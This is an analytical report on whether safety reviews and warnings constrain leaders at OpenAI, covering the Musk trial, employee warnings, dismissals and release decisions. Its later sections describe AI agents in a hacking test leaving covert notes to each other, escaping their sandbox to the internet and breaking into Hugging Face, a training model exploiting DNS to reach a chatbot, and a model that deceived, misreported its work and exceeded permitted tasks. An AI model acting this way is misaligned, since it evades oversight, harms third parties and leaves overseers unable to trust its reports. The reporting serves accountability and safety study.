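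Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. The process started when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, confided his concerns to her (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Peters reported that the memo was 52 pages long. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Sutskever had been thinking about the problem for about a year.

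Tasha McCauley, another director, explained that candour mattered so much because the nonprofit's directors were supposed to oversee the company but did not work there and depended on its managers for information. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said in a recorded deposition reported by Piedmont Exedra. According to TechCrunch, she also testified that Altman did not tell the board before OpenAI launched ChatGPT to the public, and that he had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed.

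Launching ChatGPT without telling the directors might not have broken any rule, since boards do not usually approve every product. But directors who learn about a launch when the public does cannot delay it, and this board was responsible for keeping a company with commercial investors to a charitable mission.

None of the directors described the dismissal as a dispute over releasing a particular model. It therefore tested the board's power to remove a chief executive, which backs up a release gate, rather than a release gate itself. If Heron's chief executive keeps overriding her reviewers, the last resort for Heron's directors is to replace her, and the OpenAI case gives some idea of what could happen next.

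### How he came back

The directors made Murati interim chief executive. She soon began working to bring Altman back, and they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman and any staff who left. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to ifeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report that drew on Bloomberg.

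The employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal coincided with a tender offer that would let them sell some of their shares. McCauley testified that the directors reversed their decision as staff sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore the previous arrangement. She and Toner then left the board.

Murati and Sutskever helped undo the decision, although some of the criticism behind it had come from them. Sutskever told the court he signed the letter for Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati testified that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". According to Eastern Eye, she feared that its researchers would leave for rivals such as Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company, xAI.

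Both of them could want Altman back to save the company from collapse and still think that he misled people. Murati has stood by that choice. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, no longer under oath, she said that OpenAI would probably have dissolved if she had not acted quickly. According to ifeng, Toner testified that Murati was watching to see which way the wind was blowing and did not realise that she was the one deciding its direction.

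In the Heron example, the threat of resignations helped restrain the chief executive. At OpenAI, staff threatened to resign unless the directors gave way, which put the same kind of pressure on the people trying to restrain the chief executive. Employees can protect a safety process only if they care more about keeping it than about keeping the leader.

Still, the directors may have lost partly because they handled the dismissal badly. The Verge (2026), in a reconstruction based on testimony and exhibits, called their public announcement strikingly vague. Employees read that Altman had not been candid but not what about, so they had little reason to risk their jobs and shares for the directors' judgement. Heron's board might get a better response if it dismissed its chief executive for releasing a model against a written warning and published the warning.

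The staff may have been right and the directors wrong. A binding process can produce bad decisions, as it did for King Darius, and the return of a dismissed chief executive is not in itself a disaster. But the directors had concluded that they could not do their job with Altman in charge, and they could not keep him out of the job for even a week.

This check failed to meet the definition of a binding process. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman and used it, but he returned after staff and investors resisted. Murati told the court that his leadership style did not change afterward. Campbell testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

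The narrower power to delay a release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because a dismissal threatens everyone who works for her, while delaying Heron by a month mostly annoys people. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can now delay releases. However, members who remember Altman's dismissal in November 2023 may wonder what would happen to them if the chief executive fought a delay as hard as Altman's supporters fought that dismissal.

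McCauley argued that these events showed the need for stronger government regulation. She said it is "very suboptimal" if everything comes down to one chief executive while the public good is at stake.

### Replies and cross-examination

Altman testified on 12 May and rejected the witnesses' description of him, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered that he believed so. When Molo pointed out that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that." The reports of his testimony by Bloomberg and by Ortutay and O'Brien include his general denial but no answer to Murati's specific claim about the exemption.

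In its broader defence, OpenAI argued that Musk had been content with a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), and that he was now using the courts to weaken a competitor. Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* that Altman also testified that becoming a for-profit was the only way to raise the money that safe and powerful AI required.

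This defence gives good reasons to be suspicious of Musk, but it has little to do with the DSB. Even if his motives are selfish, his witnesses may be truthful. Murati did not simply take his side. She testified that Musk, too, had created chaos among OpenAI's executives, and said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". However, she now runs Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI.

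OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to concede that building very advanced AI probably required a lot of money and that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. The second concession weakens Musk's claim to be the defender of safe AI. But it does not explain why a model reached users in India before its review, and OpenAI could be better than xAI even if OpenAI's leaders were free to ignore the DSB.

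Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, questioned Schizer about his lack of technical knowledge and his inability to value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to know what a nonprofit board is responsible for. Jackson also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked whether a lack of money had prevented it from pursuing any part of its mission. This reasonably challenged the claim that Altman had damaged the charity financially, but the board of a rich nonprofit can still be unaware of what its chief executive is doing.

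### How the case ended

On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

Because the claims failed on timing, the court did not rule on whether Altman had misled Murati or the directors, or on who was responsible for the release in India. OpenAI's win therefore does not show that its former executives' accounts are false. They testified under oath, and opposing lawyers had a chance to challenge their testimony, but the court made no finding on how it compares with Kwon's account or the company's records.

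### What a lawsuit leaves out

Musk had to show that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity. The DSB helped his case as an example of a neglected mission and of Altman's alleged dishonesty, and his lawyers had no reason to ask about models that the DSB had delayed or improved. OpenAI's lawyers had reason to raise those successes, but their main arguments, that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever and that Musk wanted control, did not depend on how well the reviews worked.

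The judge narrowed the evidence further. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). That limit was sensible for a dispute about a charity, but it gave the court little reason to determine how often models went without DSB review, or what the DSB would have found if it had examined GPT-4 before the release in India.

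Lawyers' questions also shape what witnesses appear to say. One lawyer asked Murati whether, by the autumn of 2023, she had perceived that Altman was not candid, truthful or honest with her. After a long pause, she answered, "Not always." That could refer to anything from a concealed safety problem to a tactful remark about somebody's presentation, though it sounds grave in a courtroom. Her account of the exemption is much better evidence because it includes a specific statement that she checked with a specific person.

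Both sides can also pay expert witnesses. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour, which he said was his normal consulting rate, and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000, which implies 200 to 250 hours of work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified for Musk about the dangers of AI, charged $5,000 an hour. The payments do not show that either man was wrong, but Musk's lawyers were very unlikely to hire an expert who thought that OpenAI's board had done its job well.

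Despite these faults, the lawsuit revealed material that OpenAI would probably not have published. Jurors heard about Sutskever's memo and saw text messages between Altman and Murati from the days after his dismissal. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, while Altman said he had only an indirect stake, through an investment firm he used to run. Facts like these help establish what a leader stood to gain from an early launch, which safety frameworks and system cards don't cover.

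The largest gap in the record is the lack of documents from the reviews themselves. The DSB's dated decisions would show whether it ever refused to approve a model that Altman wanted to release. Messages between Altman and Kwon from before Murati's call could show whether the exemption was an invention or a misunderstanding. Lawyers in a later case, such as the one California brought against OpenAI in November 2026, could ask for such records, though they too would choose the ones that helped their side.

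## Whether warnings and incident reports change leaders' decisions

Murati and Campbell described OpenAI's safety reviews in court about three years after the events, too late to affect what happened. Staff who raise concerns at the time can still change a decision if someone with authority listens.

Suppose the engineer who caught Heron uploading company files to a public website wants her company to stop using the model. Her warning has to get through four steps:

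1. Someone notices the problem.
2. Someone reports it.
3. A person with the power to stop the work hears about it.
4. That person decides what to do.

If a problem has an 80% chance of getting through each of four steps, only about 41% of problems reach a decision, and leaders may still decide to carry on.

Only a leader's decision about a warning shows whether the process binds her. If the engineer's report sits unread in a queue, the chief executive has not refused to stop Heron, because nobody has asked her to. She may still be responsible for the queue, since she decides how many people read reports and what powers they have.

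### Two employees' emails

In September 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in the New York Times article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The employees were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time, according to the full story as carried by DT Next. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures.

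OpenAI's executives seem to have read the employees' warning and rejected it, although according to the headline, OpenAI ignored the employees. Their reply is also a rare record of what executives wanted before anyone knew the test results.

The reporters saw the messages, so the exchange almost certainly took place. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. The story does not name the executives who replied. Employees said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. The executives did not override a formal verdict, because the warnings came from two worried employees rather than a formal release review.

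Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. His quoted reply did not address the emails. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, so readers have reason to look for gaps in its reporting too.

Outsiders who found security flaws also struggled to get OpenAI's attention. Researchers at the security company Hacktron showed that they could break into OpenAI's systems, and Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst, said that his team's report of a flaw exposing private chats stalled in the official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. Murati had also relied on personal access when she checked Altman's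 claim with the general counsel. If reports get attention only when the sender knows an executive, leaders will not hear about most of what junior staff see.

### Six weeks of signs before the Hugging Face attack

The attack began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI cut the agents off from the internet but let them fetch software through a storage service called Artifactory. During earlier training, agents had learned to leave notes for one another there. They also found ways to reach the internet through it.

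OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three occasions when staff saw some of this behavior before the attack. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

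On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked Artifactory offline. The next day, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known routes. The tests resumed on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had found a new way onto the internet and started another message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

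| What staff saw | How far the warning got | Time before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A message board and unauthorised internet access | An internal team noticed, but the significance did not reach the leaders of incident response | About six weeks |
| Agents scanning the network | On-call staff heard and advised against stopping | Two weeks |
| An outage and a break-in at Artifactory | The leaders of incident response heard about the break-in, and tests resumed after repairs | Six days |

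Responders identified the message board on 27 June, eight days before the security team opened its investigation. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI has not publicly explained why the information did not reach them, and says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs.

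The agents were supposed to attack the target in their task, not scan their developer's network. But the June decision is easier to understand given that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert during one may seem like a sign that the test is working.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that Altman knew about these signs and chose to continue, so the attack is better evidence that warnings failed to reach leaders than that leaders rejected them. The employees' emails suggest the opposite, and one of OpenAI's findings makes them more troubling. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

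The Times does not specify what the employees asked for. If it was this kind of monitoring, the executives turned down something that might have prevented the attack. But OpenAI improved its monitors afterward, using what it had learned, so the version available in the spring might have missed the attack.

OpenAI was also slow to learn what its agents had done, finding out only after Hugging Face had detected their break-in, announced it and responded to it. Hugging Face made the announcement on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's responders to agents inside its own systems, and on 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials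 and learned that it had already done so.

### Who checked OpenAI's account

In a blog post on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report, published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have". The blog post's wording comes closer to admitting a mistake. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's basic timeline is probably reliable, because companies rarely invent their own failures, but it may leave out a warning that reached somebody more senior.

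The outside investigation could not settle that. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on six days of work at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. The period they examined formally began on 26 June, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later, so they did not assess what came of the sighting in late May.

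Several OpenAI researchers said that the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May. This suggests that the behaviour was fairly well known by August, although the researchers may have learned about it only after the attack.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admitted that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this worry had influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

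The investigation includes an example of a complaint that worked. OpenAI had planned for the visitors to spend two days on site. When the visitors pointed out gaps in their data, the company invited them back twice and increased the number of agent records from about 285 to about 1,300. Giving them more time and data was a much smaller concession than delaying a release would have been.

State officials may be able to find out more about who knew what. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents. Records showing whether anyone forwarded the May sighting to an executive would considerably change what is known about the case.

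### New rules for raising the alarm

OpenAI responded by requiring responders to pause any activity that sets off one of the most severe alerts from its new monitors, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test. Even under the new rule, responders could decide that an alert about hacking during a hacking test was false and let the test continue.

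A default like this could bind leaders briefly, since nobody has to ask the chief executive before pausing. As with the SSC's power to delay a release, its strength depends on who can end the pause. OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules on this but did not say who would decide. Some of the work stayed on hold for weeks after the attack.

OpenAI's disclosure framework, announced on 16 September, deals with a different weakness. It lets any employee flag a model's misbehaviour. Suppose somebody had used it to report the message board on 26 May, and OpenAI had counted from that day and treated the report as needing a minor investigation. The target for publication, twelve business days later, would have been 11 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had met that target, Hugging Face and other companies could have watched for its agents.

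However, senior safety leaders might have decided not to investigate the report further. A swarm of agents inventing its own way to communicate could easily count as a complex case, and complex cases have no deadline. The framework also might not have helped the two employees who complained about what executives had failed to do, because it covers what models do.

Anthropic's anonymous channel makes reporting less risky, at least in a team large enough that managers can't guess who wrote the report. But the channel is for breaches of its safety policy. An engineer who thinks Anthropic is following its policy but that the policy is too weak has no breach to report. Engineers will be in that position more often as a company loosens its policy.

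Employees also need to know what the company has promised, or they might not notice when it breaks a commitment. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (Obsolete, 2025) quotes a former OpenAI employee who said that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised.

Warnings seem to have carried more weight at OpenAI after the attack. At the end of September, the company said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns raised by its researchers. Executives weighing a warning against a release date no longer had to imagine the harm, because prosecutors, journalists and an angry industry were there to remind them of it. It is encouraging that the leaders can listen, but a reporting system that works well only after a disaster will not prevent the first one.

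### Three dismissals

On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired about a week earlier published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, which they described as sharing responsibility for overseeing safety. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the METR investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the inquiry into the attack, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

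The dismissals followed a search for the source of a leak. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI's security staff later asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal reconstruction in the Hindustan Times. Some of the researchers had set their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

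OpenAI said that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust*. It told KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that each had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The two sides disagree on almost everything that matters:

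| Point in dispute | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | They never shared any outside the company | They mishandled sensitive information |
| The rules | Policies for the METR investigation were still taking shape | The policies were clear |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are normal security practice | The company had not approved Signal, though its use was not the only reason |
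| Wang's access to an executive's email | She had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake | The access itself was not the problem |
| The motive | Their safety work and advocacy | A significant breach of trust |

Neither account was given under oath or has been tested in court. OpenAI could settle several of these points by publishing the results of its investigation. Employers usually keep such files private, so its silence doesn't show that the evidence is weak. But the researchers say they never received a written explanation either, and privacy is no reason to withhold the findings from the people they concern. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

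OpenAI had tolerated much public criticism. Zvi recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for slower AI development, and the company apparently did not fire all of them.

Before they lost their jobs, both researchers had taken unwelcome messages to people with power. Korbak had argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Balesni had written a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read, and had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. This is consistent with retaliation but does not prove it.

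OpenAI could also have had mixed motives. Managers may punish a genuine breach of the rules more severely because the person who committed it has been difficult. Evidence that the three broke a policy would not rule this out. A better test would be how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal or opened the wrong email.

OpenAI's research leaders said they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside assessors inside the company. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. So far it has not, and METR is one of the four organisations it has since agreed to give access to.

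### How a dismissal affects the next report

Suppose an engineer at Heron's developer is deciding whether to report a problem. She cares about safety, so reporting is worth 5 to her, and keeping her job is worth 100. She normally thinks a report has a 2% chance of getting her fired. Her expected loss from reporting is then 2, which is less than 5, so she reports.

Then the company fires a colleague who was known for raising concerns, and explains only that he broke a rule. The engineer does not know what he did, so she raises her estimate of the risk of punishment to 8%, which makes the expected loss 8, and keeps quiet. Her colleague may have been selling secrets, and the company may have no intention of punishing anyone who reports a problem, but she can act only on what she sees.

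The company could bring her estimate back down by telling staff exactly what the colleague did wrong, or at least where the limit lies. In an agreement that gives METR staff similar access to its own employees, Anthropic said its staff should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. Anthropic might still fire somebody for breaking that rule, but other employees would know how to avoid being fired for the same reason. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind.

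Refusing to punish leaks would also mean that fewer people notice problems, because leaders who think the safety team leaks their secrets will tell the team less and show outside assessors less. A company can reasonably fire a safety researcher for leaking, but the less it explains the firing, the more caution it should expect from everyone else.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he has an obvious interest in the claim. The claim would be hard to verify even with OpenAI's records, because fewer reports could mean either that staff were afraid or that the models were behaving better.

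An earlier firing had raised the same question as the October dismissals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. This sequence does not show that OpenAI fired him because of the memo, but colleagues who knew nothing else about the case may have concluded that it did. Writing to the board gets a warning past managers who might block it, but it is hard to keep those managers from finding out.

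### People who leave and people who stay

Much of what the public hears about safety inside AI companies comes from people who have resigned. David Robinson, OpenAI's safety transparency lead, left after more than three years and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's safety culture was broken. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argued that OpenAI fixes problems after they appear, while industries such as aviation and nuclear power build in layers of protection beforehand. He thought he should have stayed to fight for a different approach, but that the company was moving too fast for that to be realistic.

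Robinson's job should have given him a good view of how OpenAI handled safety. His description also fits the emails about monitoring, since a company that waits for problems to appear will tend to reject warnings about problems that have not happened yet. But as reported, he judged the culture and did not describe a particular warning or who rejected it, so his essay adds little evidence about individual decisions.

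Senior employees also left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week of each other in February 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that their reasons varied, though ethical concerns were a common theme. One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, warned that "the world is in peril". People may leave xAI or Anthropic over the direction of the whole industry, so their departures don't by themselves show that managers rejected a specific safety report.

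Departures of safety leaders can also interrupt reports that haven't yet reached top executives. Gizmodo listed five such departures from OpenAI between May 2024 and the summer of 2026. An engineer who has spent months persuading her head of safety that a test is inadequate may have to start again with his replacement.

People who leave are more likely than their colleagues to have had a concern rejected. Suppose 20 employees at Heron's developer each raise a serious concern in a year, and leaders act on 15 of the concerns. Three of the five employees whose concerns were rejected resign and write essays about it, while nobody writes about the concerns that leaders acted on. The public hears about three failures and no successes, even though leaders acted on three-quarters of the concerns.

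But employees who stay have reasons to keep quiet about failures. Suppose instead that the leaders acted on only two of the 20 concerns. Three of the other 18 employees resign and speak out, and 15 stay and keep quiet because they need the salary, own shares or hope to have more success next time. The public hears the same three stories, although the leaders acted on fewer concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described complaints by former OpenAI employees in 2024 that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop people from criticising it. Such agreements could hide failures even when the people who know about them have left.

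The number of critics is therefore a poor measure of how often leaders listen. A claim is more useful if it comes with something others can check, so the emails the Times saw are better evidence than a resignation essay. OpenAI's admission about the early signs is better still, because the company had a strong incentive to leave it out.

Nobody appears to have published a survey of staff at these companies about what happened to their warnings. The closest thing is the petition on slowing AI development. Wang counted 1,386 signatures, including her own, and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all employees at the leading developers, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The signatures show that many insiders worry about the pace of development, but not whether the other 90% disagree, are afraid to sign or never saw the petition. People could also sign without ever having raised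 a concern at work.

An anonymous survey could ask employees whether they had seen a safety problem in the past year, whether they reported it, whether anyone with authority replied, and what changed. An outside body would have to run it, because staff who are afraid to report a problem are unlikely to say so in a survey run by their employer.

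## Release and training decisions that can be observed

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, delays one or stops training one, though they rarely see the warnings that employees send to executives. To tell from such a decision whether a safety process binds the leaders, we also need to know what the process found, what the leaders wanted, who decided, what the company gave up and whether a rule required the decision. Companies usually announce what they found and sometimes what they gave up, but they seldom disclose what their leaders wanted.

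### Launches under time pressure

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, three anonymous employees told the Washington Post that the company had rushed the safety tests to meet its launch date, according to Ayag's report for the news site Rappler. One said that OpenAI "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and "basically failed at the process". Lindsey Held, a company spokesperson, replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the work had been stressful for staff. OpenAI had also spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators in several cities ready to run tests.

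In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international scheme in which developers describe their safety practices, OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries had tested GPT-4o for weaknesses. Some had access to versions of the model for several months before launch. This is compatible with the employees' account, because outsiders could have spent months on early versions while staff had very little time to test the final one.

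Nobody has reported that the tests gave OpenAI a reason to wait, so its leaders had no refusal to override. The employees complained that the schedule left little room for a refusal. If Heron's reviewers need three weeks and get one, the chief executive may never have to overrule them, because they won't have finished. Booking a party early is limited evidence, though, because a company can cancel it. Evidence that the reviewers asked for more time and did not get it would be much stronger.

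Critics often cite Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 as models released in 2025 before their safety documentation was published. If they are right, the delay shows only that the companies did not make publication a condition of release. Each company may have finished its tests on time and been slow to write them up, or it may have released the model first and tested it afterwards.

### GPT-6 Astra crosses a written threshold

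On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before deployment.

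Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available because he did not think it was a good strategy to "keep powerful models to a chosen few", according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). This is one of the few cases in which a chief executive has publicly said what he wanted while the safety process was producing bad news.

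Further tests confirmed the concern. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in work led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September. The threshold had been theoretical until then, as Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* noted.

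OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful cyber requests and arranged to monitor its use. Amelia Glaese, a vice president overseeing safety, warned that the extra measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". On 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited group of organisations. In its launch announcement, OpenAI promised paying ChatGPT users access over the following days, though the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

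Altman therefore got most of what he had said he wanted. The framework allowed the release of a Critical model if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. If he was content with a restricted version from the start, the process never overruled him.

Astra may still count as weak evidence of binding. OpenAI wrote the threshold in April 2025, before anyone at the company could have known which model would reach it first. On paper, the SAG decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so leaders could not classify Astra as they pleased. The classification also had consequences that a company trying to move quickly would presumably have preferred to avoid, including stalled research and a product that sometimes blocks honest customers.

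The same release shows how narrow a threshold can be. InfoQ reported that Astra's system card described a substantial decline in monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from what a model writes and does. OpenAI released the model anyway. The decline apparently did not meet a written threshold that came with duties, as the cyber finding had. A chief executive who obeys a strict rule about hacking may still be entirely free to decide about a danger the rule does not cover.

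OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations of the model's alignment by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The company published the card on the day the release began, so readers could not learn about the decline from it in time to object.

### Two pauses in training

On 18 August, between its two announcements about Astra, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen the closed environments in which models train, attack those environments itself and expand its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had earlier stopped some research jobs after the attack on Hugging Face. In these jobs, models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet.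 OpenAI assessed each job before letting it resume.

OpenAI described the costs and delays to its research as significant. It estimated that monitoring a model added 20% to the computing needed to run that model. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Spending on this scale suggests that the pause was more than symbolic, but it does not show that anyone forced the company's leaders to pause, because leaders also spend heavily on things they want.

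The framework explains only part of the August pause. It requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and OpenAI had been treating Astra as possibly Critical since 7 August, so it had a reason to stop insecure work on Astra. But the pause seems to have covered other models too, none of which had been blocked at a release gate. OpenAI also cited its agents' break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for the pause.

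OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until it had "more evidence of alignment". It did not publish a measure of how much would be enough. The run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical. If the run involved Astra or a more capable successor, a dated approval would show whether the safeguards for a Critical model were ready when it restarted.

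A second stop followed on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a fault in the DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. The model contacted a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant to keep the model offline. A monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

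That is slow by OpenAI's August rule, which gives staff 30 minutes to dismiss a severe alert before they must pause the activity. If this alert counted as severe, the run continued for about two hours longer than the rule allowed. Staff may have placed it in a lower category or spent the time working out what had happened. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the alert's category and when staff responded.

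OpenAI then stopped all training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The stop lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The two reports are consistent if the 11 days began on the day of the escape.

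In July, OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests only two days after finding that someone had taken control of an internal storage service. The 11-day stop over a few unauthorised messages to a chatbot was a much more cautious response. Stopping everything may have been wise, but it was a choice, because the August rule required staff to pause only the affected activity.

### The model that did not launch

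OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, as reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). In internal tests, the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and had sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without first checking with the user, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

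Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the new model was less "lazy", or less likely to give up when a task became hard, but that training a model to persist may also make it carry on when it should stop and ask. Jain said that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, and that this one did not quite meet it.

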